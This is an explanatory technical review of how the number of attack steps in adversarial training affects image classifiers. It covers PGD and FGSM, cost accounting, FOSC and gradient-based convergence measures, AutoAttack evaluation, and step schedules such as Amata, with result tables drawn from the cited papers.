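# Increasing the number of attack steps during adversarial training, in convolutional networks and vision transformers

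## Adversarial training and what an attack step is

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a set limit, so that a model misclassifies it. Adversarial training, the standard defence for image classifiers, attacks the current batch of images at every update and then trains the network on the altered copies. Each attack step makes a small change to the image in a direction given by the network's own gradient, which requires another pass through the network. With ten steps per batch, a common choice, the attack takes up most of the computing time. The extra steps may not be equally useful throughout training. A network that has barely begun to learn is easy to fool, so one or two steps may work as well as ten, while a nearly finished network may need all ten.

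Most of the evidence comes from two collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cat, frog and truck. It is small enough that a research group can train dozens of networks on it. CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images but a hundred classes. ImageNet, in its usual version, has about 1.28 million training images in a thousand classes, at much higher resolution, so even one adversarial training run takes a lot of computation.

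A convolutional network, such as a ResNet or its wider variant, the WideResNet, passes small filters over the picture with the same weights at every position. This design builds in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches, turns each patch into a vector, and uses attention to give each patch a weighted mixture of information from the others. It has much less built-in knowledge of images. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022) explains that standard training makes up for this with heavy data augmentation, which blends, cuts and erases parts of the training pictures. Because the two designs differ, a finding about attack steps in convolutional networks may not apply to vision transformers.

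### The objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that nearly everyone now uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image and y for its correct label. The pair (x, y) comes from a data distribution D, and E is the average over D (in practice, over the training set). L is the loss, usually cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The perturbation δ has one entry for every colour value of every pixel, and S is the set of allowed perturbations, in which no entry exceeds ε in either direction. The perturbation budget ε is typically 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Image files store each colour value as a whole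 number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift each value by up to eight levels. Many implementations also keep the altered image within the valid pixel range, and *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes this condition in the definition of S.

The bracketed part is the inner maximisation, which searches for the allowed change to the input that increases the loss most. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed input. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget. An attack solves it approximately, and the number of steps determines how much computation goes into the approximation.

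### From one step to several

The cheapest solver takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived it by treating the loss as a straight-line function of the image. In that case the loss changes by the sum, over all colour values, of the change in each value times its gradient. The sum is largest when every value moves by the full ε in the direction of its own gradient's sign:

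$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so changes too small to notice in any one value can add up to a large change in the output. The formula gives the exact worst case for logistic regression. For a deep network, its accuracy depends on the straight-line approximation, which can be poor over a distance of 8/255. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with a large budget, the networks had no robustness to attacks of several steps.

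Their own attack was projected gradient descent, PGD, which takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The step size α sets how far one step moves each value. The projection Π moves any value outside the budget back to the budget's edge. PGD-K is PGD with K of these steps.

For example, a colour value is 120 on a scale of 0 to 255, with ε = 8/255 and α = 4/255. The attack can move this value anywhere from 112 to 128, four levels per step. In this example, it starts from a randomly chosen value of 123.

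| Stage | Sign of gradient | After the move | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | none | 123 | 123 |
| Step 1 | + | 127 | 127 |
| Step 2 | + | 131 | 128 |
| Step 3 | − | 124 | 124 |

Step 2 pushes the value past the upper limit of 128, and the projection brings it back to 128. By step 3 the other 3,071 values have also changed, so the gradient for this value has changed sign and making the pixel brighter no longer raises the loss. FGSM takes only one step, so it would have moved the value from 120 to 128 or 112 and left it there.

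The effect of the step count depends on the step size, because K steps of size α can move a value by at most K times α. At four levels a step, an attack needs four steps to cross the range from 112 to 128. Mądry's group used seven steps of two levels in their CIFAR-10 attack, enough to reach the edge of the range from the centre but not quite enough to cross it. Once an attack has enough steps to cross the range, more steps add little robustness. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, trained networks with 10 to 40 steps of size ε/6 and found almost the same final robustness at every step count.

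The random start matters most when the attack has only one step. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained one CIFAR-10 network with FGSM from the unaltered image and another with FGSM from a random point within the budget. Under a strong PGD attack, the first classified 0.00% of test images correctly and the second 44.01%. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the benefit to the size of the perturbations rather than their variety. A random start followed by a step and a projection gives a smaller perturbation on average, and the straight-line approximation is more accurate over short distances. The random start helps less as the budget grows. At 16/255, one-step training with a random start reached 22.24%, compared with 30.65% for PGD-10 training. A later section covers the collapse to zero, which is called catastrophic overfitting.

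### What a step costs

Each attack step needs a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute its gradient with respect to the image. After K steps, one more forward and backward pass updates the weights. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) therefore estimate in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that PGD-K training takes roughly K+1 times as much computation as standard training. PGD-10 needs 11 pairs of passes per batch, and one-step training needs 2. The extra computation is needed only during training, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the finished model is no slower to use than an ordinary one.

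Measured training times are somewhat lower than the formula predicts. On CIFAR-100, Shafahi and colleagues needed 811 minutes for standard training of a WideResNet, 2,053 for PGD-2 training and 5,157 for PGD-7, so each of the last five steps added about 620 minutes on average. Going from two steps to seven raised accuracy under a 20-step attack from 17.08% to 22.76% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 67.94% to 59.87%.

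Backward passes do not all require the same amount of computation, which may explain part of the gap between the formula's estimate and measured training time. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) counts arithmetic operations in units of one forward pass. A weight update needs a backward pass of about two units, but an attack step needs only the gradient with respect to the image, which takes about one. The paper's ten-step training used TRADES, a loss that compares the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, and took 27 units, nine times the 3 units of standard training. By the same count, plain PGD-10 takes about 23 units and one-step training about 5.

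Either way, raising the number of steps evenly from one to ten over a run could cut computation by about two fifths, because the run would average 5.5 steps, or 6.5 pairs of passes per batch instead of 11. Leading methods have mostly kept the number of steps fixed and used extra computation for other things. Bartoldson's group used ten steps of size 2/255 throughout and trained its best model on 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the size of the original training set.

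### Three meanings of convergence

Papers on this subject use "convergence" in three different senses, so a claim that a schedule "converges better" is hard to judge without knowing which one is meant.

An attack can converge, meaning that further steps no longer raise the loss on a given image. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss level off after a small number of PGD steps. When they restarted the attack 100,000 times from random points around the same image, the final losses clustered tightly. They concluded that PGD reaches about as high a loss as any attack that relies on gradients. This was too optimistic, because the loss can level off below its maximum. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at seven fixed step sizes, from ε/100 to 2ε. An attack that adapted its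 own step size reached a higher loss in every case. The loss is therefore a weak guide to whether an attack has finished, and Wang's group proposed a direct measure, FOSC, which the next section explains.

The weights can also be said to converge, when the training loss stops falling. Converged weights are not necessarily the most robust. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) plots the training of a ResNet-18 with a 10-step attack. Accuracy on attacked test images jumps just after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), and then declines as training continues. This decline is called robust overfitting, and it means that a comparison between two methods can depend on the epoch at which each stopped training.

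Finally, researchers say that a method converges faster when it reaches a given level of robustness in less time. Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% accuracy under PGD in 6 minutes, against 10 hours for the best earlier fast method. Much of that gain came from a better learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, not from changes to the attack steps. With the same improvements, PGD-7 training took 69 minutes and reached 50.69%. The best one-step run in that comparison took 12 minutes and reached 46.06%, so it was nearly six times faster but more than four percentage points less accurate under attack.

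### How to read a robustness score

Clean accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly without an attack. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a particular attack, so the figure means little unless the attack is named. The CIFAR-10 model that Mądry's group trained with PGD-7 had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. An attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists, so robust accuracy under any given attack is an upper bound on the model's true robustness.

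PGD-20 has been the usual test, but it can overstate robustness, partly because of its fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss. Adding steps does not fix either problem. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks towards zero as the network's confidence in the correct class approaches 100%. Rounding can then turn the gradient into exact zeros, which stops the attack. Multiplying a network's output scores by a large constant can produce this effect without changing its decisions. Croce and Hein found one published model that kept 79.67% accuracy under a 100-step attack on the cross-entropy loss but only 40.22% under their full test.

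That full test, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if all four fail on it. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls. One uses cross-entropy, and the other targets nine wrong classes in turn, using a loss that does not change when the output scores are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes without using gradients, so it can still work when a network's gradients are useless. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published models with deterministic defences. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one model, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. Mądry's model held up fairly well, with a robust accuracy of 44.04%.

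Accuracy under PGD can still overstate robustness. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a small module to a ResNet-18, which raises its PGD-20 accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 49.12% to 58.66%. Under AutoAttack, accuracy rises only from 44.28% to 47.28%. Other attacks sometimes find adversarial examples that AutoAttack misses, so RobustBench, the public leaderboard that relies on AutoAttack, also lists the best known accuracy figure for each model, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes. Among the leaderboard models reviewed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the most robust on CIFAR-10 has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% under AutoAttack, while the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% on clean images.

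This matters because much of the evidence about attack steps predates AutoAttack. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021) has a table of published results from tests that range from a single FGSM step to PGD-1000. The three methods in the table that make the attack harder as training proceeds all have scores under PGD-7 or PGD-20. Differences of a few points on such tests are unreliable. Two strong CIFAR-10 models in Croce and Hein's study had reported robust accuracies of 58% and 56.30%, but under AutoAttack they scored 53.42% and 56.03% respectively, which reversed their order.

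## How to measure the strength of a training attack

To decide how many attack steps to use during training, a researcher needs to measure the strength of the training attack as well as the robustness of the finished network. Papers on the subject may call an attack "stronger" because it takes more steps, takes larger steps, has a larger budget, or finds a better solution to the inner maximisation. Researchers set the step count, step size and budget in advance, but they have to measure how good the solution is.

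### Steps, step size and budget

A larger budget lets an attack make larger changes to an image, and adding steps without raising the budget does not. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale pictures of clothing. One network trained with a budget of 0.1, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and another with 0.2. Under a 20-step attack with a budget of 0.1, the first network classified 72.98% of test images correctly. When the attack's budget doubled to 0.2, the first network's accuracy fell to 8.35%, while the second classified 68.24% correctly.

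Taking more steps or larger steps changes only how the attack searches, not the optimization problem. The effects of step count and step size are hard to separate because together they determine how far the attack can move. Wang and colleagues point out that 12 steps of ε/6 add up to 2ε, the full width of the allowed range. Such an attack can reach either edge of the range from any random start, provided the gradient keeps its sign.

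Ten attack steps can do less damage than one if the steps are too small. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that PGD was weaker than FGSM on two cybersecurity datasets, and that a conventional step size of 0.01 gave the weakest ten-step attack of the five sizes it compared. The paper attributes this to repeated projection back into the budget, but projection leaves a value on the edge of the budget, so it should not weaken the attack in this way. A more likely cause is that ten steps of 0.01 cover only a third of a budget of 0.30, which FGSM covers in one step.

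Steps can also be too large. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so its steps do not shrink near a peak, and it may jump back and forth across the top. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) notes that such steps can fail to converge even on convex problems, the simplest kind to optimise. Croce and Hein tried steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on 43 models, with and without momentum. Steps of ε/4 with momentum most often gave the lowest robust accuracy. Steps of 2ε worked best mainly on models whose gradients were misleading.

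### FOSC

The first-order stationary condition, FOSC, measures the quality of the solution directly. Wang's group adapted it from the Frank–Wolfe gap, a stopping test for optimisation under constraints. Let x⁰ be the original image, x^k the image after k attack steps, and g the gradient of the loss at x^k. Then

$$c(x^k) = \max_{\|x - x^0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \langle x - x^k,\, g\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. If the loss were linear with slope g, c(x^k) would be the most that any further allowed change could add to it. The value is never negative, because staying at x^k is allowed and adds zero.

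The maximum has a simple formula. Adding and subtracting x⁰ splits the inner product in two:

$$\langle x - x^k, g\rangle = \langle x - x^0, g\rangle - \langle x^k - x^0, g\rangle$$

Only the first term on the right depends on x. By the argument behind FGSM, it is largest when every colour value moves by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. Each value then contributes ε times the size of its own gradient, and the total is ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g. So

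$$c(x^k) = \varepsilon\|g\|_1 - \langle x^k - x^0,\, g\rangle$$

A simple example is a two-pixel image for which the loss has a constant gradient g = (2, −1). Here ‖g‖₁ is 3, and the loss rises when the first pixel gets brighter and the second gets darker.

| Displacement from the original | Inner product with g | FOSC |
|---|---|---|
| (−ε, ε) | −3ε | 6ε |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3ε |
| (ε, −ε/2) | 2.5ε | 0.5ε |
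| (ε, −ε) | 3ε | 0 |

At (ε, −ε/2), the first pixel is at its limit. The second can still move by ε/2 with a slope of 1, so the remaining gain is 0.5ε. At (ε, −ε), both pixels are at the limits towards which the gradient pushes them, so the remaining gain is zero.

FOSC is therefore zero in two cases: when the gradient is zero, or when every value with a nonzero gradient is already at the edge its gradient points toward. The size of the gradient alone is a poor test because it misses the second case. For example, at the best corner of the two-pixel example, the gradient is as large as it was at the start.

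FOSC has two practical quirks. It grows in proportion to the gradient, so a network with a steeper loss gets a higher value even if the attack makes the same pixel changes. The formula also ignores the valid pixel range. A black pixel cannot get darker, but if its gradient is negative, the formula still counts darkening it as a possible gain. Researchers still use the measure, and *DAC-LoRA* (2025) relies on it to set the strength of a training attack.

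### Does FOSC track robustness?

Wang's group tested FOSC on an eight-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10, using a budget ε of 8/255 and a step size of ε/4. They attacked the test images in the same way and sorted the results into 20 groups by FOSC, from 0 to 0.1. As FOSC decreased across the groups, the network's accuracy fell and its average loss rose, both roughly linearly. They also followed 20 randomly chosen images through the attack. FOSC fell towards zero on all of them, while the loss levelled off at very different values. A FOSC of zero has the same meaning for every image, but a loss of 2 may be the maximum for one image and only halfway to the maximum for another.

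Next they trained networks using 20-step attacks with step sizes from ε/8 to ε. Step sizes of ε/2 and ε/4 produced the most robust networks. In the last epoch, the training examples of these networks also had FOSC values more concentrated around zero, although the loss distributions were almost identical across step sizes. Even the smallest steps could cover 2.5ε in total, so distance alone does not explain why some step sizes did better. As the previous section reported, robustness hardly changed when they kept the step size at ε/6 and raised the number of steps from 10 to 40. The FOSC distributions hardly changed either.

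These tests support FOSC as a better monitor than the loss, but they do not establish that a lower FOSC during training causes robustness. The 20 groups contain different images, and an image may be easy to fool for reasons unrelated to how well the attack converged. The comparison between training runs involves only a few networks, and changing the step size altered other features of the attack besides its FOSC. Robustness could also cause the low FOSC in the last epoch, if a robust network has a smoother loss surface on which an attack converges more easily. To separate these explanations, researchers have to control FOSC during training, as a method in a later section does.

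### The size of the gradient

A cheaper measure drops the position of the image and keeps only the gradient. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Guided Dynamic Efficient Adversarial Training*, add up the gradient's absolute values over the training set X:

$$l_X = \sum_{x \in X} \|\nabla_x L(\theta, x', y)\|_1$$

Here x′ is the attacked version of x. The attack has already computed these gradients, so the sum takes almost no extra computation. The paper treats a small value as a sign that the attacked images lie near local maxima of the loss and that the loss surface is flat and smooth.

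Its theoretical support is an inequality about the smoothness constant l_xx, which limits how fast the gradient can change as the image changes:

$$\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x', y) - \nabla_x L(\theta, x^*, y)\|_1 \le l_{xx}\,\|x' - x^*\|_\infty$$

Suppose that x* is a point within the budget where the gradient is zero. Its term on the left then disappears. Both x′ and x* lie within ε of the original image, so no colour value differs by more than 2ε between them. The paper uses a looser limit, 2ε|x|, where |x| is the number of entries in the image, and arrives at

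$$\frac{\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x', y)\|_1}{2\varepsilon |x|} \le l_{xx}$$

A large gradient at the attacked image thus implies that the loss surface bends sharply somewhere nearby. A small gradient, however, is compatible with any amount of bending, because the inequality only gives a lower limit for l_xx.

The argument also assumes that a point with zero gradient exists, but the loss can reach its maximum at a corner of the budget without one. In the two-pixel example, the gradient is (2, −1) everywhere, so there is no such point. The smoothness constant is zero but the left side of the inequality is 3/(4ε), so the inequality fails. FOSC is correctly zero at the best corner, while the sum of the gradient's absolute values is 3 in every row of the table.

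In closed form, FOSC is ε‖g‖₁ minus an inner product that lies between −ε‖g‖₁ and ε‖g‖₁, so FOSC lies between 0 and 2ε‖g‖₁. A tiny gradient therefore guarantees a tiny FOSC, but FOSC can be small or large when the gradient is large.

This makes changes in l_X hard to interpret. In ten-epoch runs on CIFAR-10, Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that l_X rose gradually under PGD-7 as the network became more robust. They concluded that a fixed attack produces worse and worse examples. That may be right, but l_X would also rise if the loss became steeper while the attack kept reaching the best corner. A sudden jump is more informative. In a one-step training run with a step size of 12/255, l_X jumped at epoch 23, just as the network lost its robustness to multi-step attacks.

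### Two cases that mislead the measures

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients stop leading attacks to adversarial examples that still exist. In the flat form of masking, the gradient is almost zero, as happens with extremely confident networks. Croce and Hein examined a CIFAR-10 model in which nearly every entry of the gradient was exactly zero. Dividing the model's output scores by a constant restored the gradients and made the same attack far more effective. On the original model, FOSC and l_X would both be close to zero, the value for a perfectly converged attack, even though the attack had made little progress.

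Masking can also come from a rugged loss surface, where the gradient is large but changes direction over short distances. FOSC detects this kind of masking well. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 with the TRADES loss. With one common setting, 7 of 10 runs that differed only in their random seed ended with inflated scores. One of these networks had an accuracy of 28.72% under PGD-10 but 10.42% under AutoAttack, compared with 24.41% and 20.27% for a normal run. PGD-10 accuracy ranked the worse network higher. During the faulty run, PGD-10 accuracy fluctuated only slightly, while FOSC jumped within a single epoch.

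Li and colleagues treat a smaller FOSC as a sign of less masking. That holds for rugged loss surfaces, but on a flat one a smaller FOSC can be a sign of more masking. A low FOSC is therefore evidence against masking only if the gradient is not also close to zero, or if an attack that needs no gradients, such as Square Attack, finds no more adversarial examples than PGD does.

The other difficult case is a poor local maximum. Suppose the loss for a single pixel is 1 at the dark edge of its range and 3 at the bright edge, with a dip in between. An attack that starts on the dark side of the dip moves to the dark edge and stops there. FOSC is zero at that edge because the gradient points outwards and the pixel cannot move any further, but it would also be zero at the bright edge. The size of the gradient does not show which edge has the higher loss either, because it measures only the slope.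 If the lower peak were inside the range, the gradient would vanish there and both measures would be zero. FOSC is also zero at the bottom of the dip, where the loss is lowest.

Both measures use only the gradient at one point, so they cannot detect higher maxima of the loss elsewhere. The plain loss is more useful here because it shows which of two attacks on the same image did better, although it cannot show whether an attack has finished. Running the attack from several random starts and comparing the final losses can therefore reveal a poor maximum that FOSC misses.

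### What later steps add

A second attack step is useful if the gradient's direction has changed since the first. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) measures this change with the cosine similarity between the gradient at the attack's random start and the gradient after one step. The similarity is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. One-step training already computes both gradients, so the check adds almost no computation. When the similarity is close to 1, a second step would move the input in almost the same direction as the first, so one longer step would work nearly as well. In an FGSM training run on CIFAR-10, the similarity began to drop at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under PGD visibly diverged from accuracy under FGSM.

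The gains from additional attack steps shrink quickly. Durgule recorded every step of 20-step attacks on 3,000 images per network, with a step size of ε/4, and found that the average loss levelled off before the last step. He also draws the broader conclusion that the shape of this loss curve does not reveal robustness, but his comparison mixes two attack budgets. His two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves at a budget of 0.1 and very different accuracies at 0.2. At 0.1, their accuracies were also similar, at 72.98% and 75.26%. His result for gradient direction is stronger because it uses a single budget. At 0.1, the average similarity between successive gradients at the start of the attack was 0.758 for one network and 0.198 for the other, although the two were nearly equally robust.

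Hou, Gao and Liu (2025), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, measured how much a ResNet-18's activations (its layers' outputs) and gradients changed from step to step during ten-step attacks on CIFAR-10. In the last layer of an adversarially trained network, the activations changed by 6.5% at first, then by 0.6% from the fourth measurement onward. In an ordinary network, the change in the last layer fell from 38.5% to about 8%. In the adversarially trained network, the first layer's gradient soon changed by less than 1% per step, but the last layer's kept changing by about 20%, so the figures only partly support the paper's claim that gradients settle as quickly as activations.

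Much of the computation in later steps is therefore repetition, so Hou and colleagues reuse a layer's old output whenever its input has changed by less than a threshold. With a fixed threshold of 2.5%, adversarial training used 45% of the usual operations and reached 48.78% robust accuracy, against 48.75% for ordinary PGD training. With a threshold of 5%, it used 14% of the operations, and robust accuracy fell to 37.59%. The abstract overstates the savings by claiming comparable results with 30% of the computation, since the run in the detailed results that used 28% reached only 43.66%. For the same amount of computation, reusing old outputs gave a stronger attack than cutting the number of steps, so the later steps are not useless.

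On some images, further steps achieve nothing. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that when PGD fails to fool a network, it often returns to a point it has already visited. Each step depends only on the current point, so the attack then repeats the same loop. In one loop on a robust CIFAR-10 model, the attack alternated between two points. The signs of successive gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.7, so about 15% of the colour values reversed direction at each step. Stopping at the first repeated point cut the number of steps by up to 96% without changing the measured robustness.

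This kind of loop can keep FOSC above zero. A value that jumps back and forth across a peak always has a gradient pointing into the allowed range, so FOSC indicates that the attack could still improve. More steps of the same size will never achieve that improvement, but smaller steps might. A high FOSC can therefore be a reason to change the step size rather than the number of steps.

The number of useful steps also varies widely between images. On an undefended ImageNet network, Doldo and colleagues needed a median of three steps of ε/4 to cause a mistake. Even on robust networks, most of the images that PGD could fool took relatively few steps, but some took thousands. The training attack is meant to maximise the loss, so further steps can still be useful after the first mistake if they raise the loss. Even so, a single step count for the whole batch will be too high for some images and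 too low for others.

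## Schedules fixed before training starts

The simplest step schedule depends only on the epoch. Before training, the researcher chooses the number of attack steps for the start and end of the run and a rule for getting from one to the other. In *Amata*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2020) proposed adding steps at a constant rate. They reasoned that rough adversarial examples are good enough in the first epochs because the network is still learning basic features.

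### How Amata works

At the start of epoch t, in a run of T epochs, Amata sets the step count and the step size:

$$K_t = K_{\min} + (K_{\max} - K_{\min})\,\frac{t}{T}, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\tau}{K_t}$$

The first formula increases the number of attack steps linearly from K_min to K_max. The second divides a fixed total distance, τ, equally among the steps. The attack is ordinary PGD, started from the unaltered images instead of a random point.

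Ye's group trained for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 with K_min = 2, K_max = 10, τ = 20/255 and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The last column below includes the forward and backward passes for the weight update.

| Epoch | Attack steps | Step size | Pairs of passes per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10/255 | 3 |
| 25 | 4 | 5/255 | 5 |
| 50 | 6 | 3.3/255 | 7 |
| 75 | 8 | 2.5/255 | 9 |
| End of run | 10 | 2/255 | 11 |

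Amata's steps shrink as their number grows, so the attack can always move a value by 20/255 in total, or 2.5 times the budget. Even the two-step attack can therefore reach the edge of the allowed range. Its first step of ten levels overshoots the edge, and the projection brings the value back to eight levels from the original, where FGSM would put it. The second step leaves the value there if the gradient keeps its sign. If the sign flips, the value moves back ten levels, to two levels on the other side of the original. Each value can end in only four positions (8 or 2 levels above or below the original), while ten steps of two levels can end in nine, so the attack searches more finely towards the end of training.

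### What the schedule should save

The step count averages about 6 over the run, so Amata needs about 7 pairs of passes per batch. PGD-10 needs 11, so Amata should take about 64% as long. It actually took 14,309 seconds, which is 62% of PGD-10's 23,108. The small difference could come from rounding, since the formula gives a fractional step count in most epochs and the published algorithm does not specify how to round it. Always rounding down would give 59%.

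Amata saves a larger share of the training time when a run stops early, because the early epochs use fewer attack steps. It took 3,045 seconds to exceed 45% robust accuracy, 44% of the 6,944 seconds that PGD-10 needed. According to the paper's abstract, Amata takes a third to a half of the usual computing time, which fits this comparison but not the complete run.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Ye's group trained a PreAct ResNet-18 with six methods. FAT stops each attack near the decision boundary, and Wang's group based the FOSC method on its own measure of convergence. Ye's group ran the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack for 100 iterations.

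| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | CW | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no attack | 94.75% | 0.0% | 0.23% | 2,100 |
| PGD-2 | 90.16% | 31.70% | 13.36% | 6,913 |
| PGD-10 | 85.27% | 47.31% | 51.73% | 23,108 |
| FAT | 89.30% | 41.34% | 41.16% | 14,586 |
| FOSC method | 85.29% | 47.75% | 47.70% | 26,127 |
| Amata | 85.52% | 47.62% | 52.94% | 14,309 |

Amata was about as robust as PGD-10 and needed much less computation. It is hard to conclude that it was more robust, because the paper reports neither repeated runs nor AutoAttack scores. Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) trained the same kind of network with PGD five times in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* and found a standard deviation of 0.17 percentage points in robust accuracy. With that much variation, two single runs could easily differ by the 0.31 points that separate Amata from PGD-10 under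 PGD-20. The CW scores are not directly comparable with the PGD-20 scores because the CW attack used its own budget setting of 0.5, which may be why some networks scored higher under CW.

The PGD-2 row is a poor test of whether the number of steps has to grow. The PGD baselines used steps of 2/255, so PGD-2 could move a value by only 4/255, half the budget, while Amata's two-step attack could use the full budget. Even one-step training, with a random start and a large step, did much better than this PGD-2 run, reaching 46.14% in Li's experiments under a harder test. The table therefore does not separate the benefit of adding steps from the benefit of making a short attack's steps large enough. A run with six steps of 3.3/255 throughout would have separated them with the same amount of computation as Amata, but the paper does not include one.

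Its results on the MNIST handwritten digits have the same weakness. Training with PGD-10, PGD-20 and PGD-40 gave robust accuracies of 68.07%, 85.23% and 90.56%, while a schedule that increased from 5 to 40 steps reached 91.47% in 64% of PGD-40's training time. But with a step size of 0.01 and a perturbation budget of 0.3, neither PGD-10 nor PGD-20 could reach the limit of the budget when starting from the original image.

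### Larger images and other curves

Ye and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 21 epochs on Caltech256, a dataset of 30,607 photographs in 257 categories, and increased the number of attack steps from 10 to 20. For ImageNet, they combined Amata with the "free" training of Shafahi's group, which uses each backward pass both to alter the images and to update the weights. Free training repeats this m times on each batch before moving to the next. Amata raised m from 2 to 4 during the run and halved the step size, while ordinary free training kept m at 4.

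| Dataset and method | Clean accuracy | Weakest attack | PGD-20 | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256, PGD-20 training | 65.7% | 29.7% (PGD-5) | 28.5% | 28.5% (PGD-100) |
| Caltech256, Amata | 66.1% | 29.6% (PGD-5) | 28.3% | 28.3% (PGD-100) |
| ImageNet, free training | 60.57% | 32.1% (PGD-10) | 31.5% | 31.3% (PGD-50) |
| ImageNet, free training with Amata | 59.7% | 31.8% (PGD-10) | 31.2% | 31.0% (PGD-50) |

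On Caltech256, Amata reached 28% robust accuracy in 3,403 seconds, 31% less time than the 4,956 seconds PGD-20 training took. On ImageNet, it reached 30% in 948 minutes, against 1,318, a 28% reduction. Final robust accuracy was slightly lower in both cases. These results also lack AutoAttack scores and repeated runs. The ImageNet result is weaker evidence about attack steps because lowering m in free training also removes weight updates.

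On MNIST, the group also tried a curved schedule in which the step count rises in proportion to 1 − e^(−ηt). They varied η from 0.1 to 5 and found no improvement over the linear schedule. All of these curves rise fastest at the beginning, so the group did not test keeping the step count low for longer, which would take less compute.

### One step for most of the run, then PGD

Li's group tested a schedule that used a one-step attack for 70 epochs and then switched to PGD-10. Early stopping ended the run at epoch 78, so the PGD-10 phase, which takes more compute, lasted fewer than ten epochs. The group placed the switch a few epochs before the learning rate cut at epoch 75 because the best network usually appears soon after such a cut.

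When Li and colleagues tried one-step training with a random start on 25 random seeds, every run suffered catastrophic overfitting by epoch 70. To guard against this, they measured accuracy under PGD on a batch of validation images every 20 training batches. If it had fallen by more than ten percentage points, they trained with PGD-10 for the next 20 batches, which was enough to restore the network's robustness. The main switch is fixed in advance, but training in the first stage depends on these checks.

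The results below are averages over five runs on CIFAR-10. The test was a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts, again without AutoAttack.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, 30 epochs | 83.41% | 46.14% | 12 |
| One-step with safeguard | 83.54% | 48.43% | 28 |
| PGD-10 | 83.43% | 51.74% | 166 |
| One-step with safeguard, then PGD-10 | 83.18% | 53.09% | 41 |

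The two-stage run took 24% as long as PGD-10, close to the 27% expected from counting passes. It used 2 pairs of passes per batch for 70 epochs and 11 for the other 8, while PGD-10 used 11 for all 78.

Its higher robust accuracy comes only partly from the step schedule, because the first stage also used half the perturbation budget, 4/255 instead of 8/255. When Li's group made the same budget change in ordinary PGD training, robust accuracy rose from 51.74% to 52.14%. The budget change alone does not explain the remaining gap of about one point.

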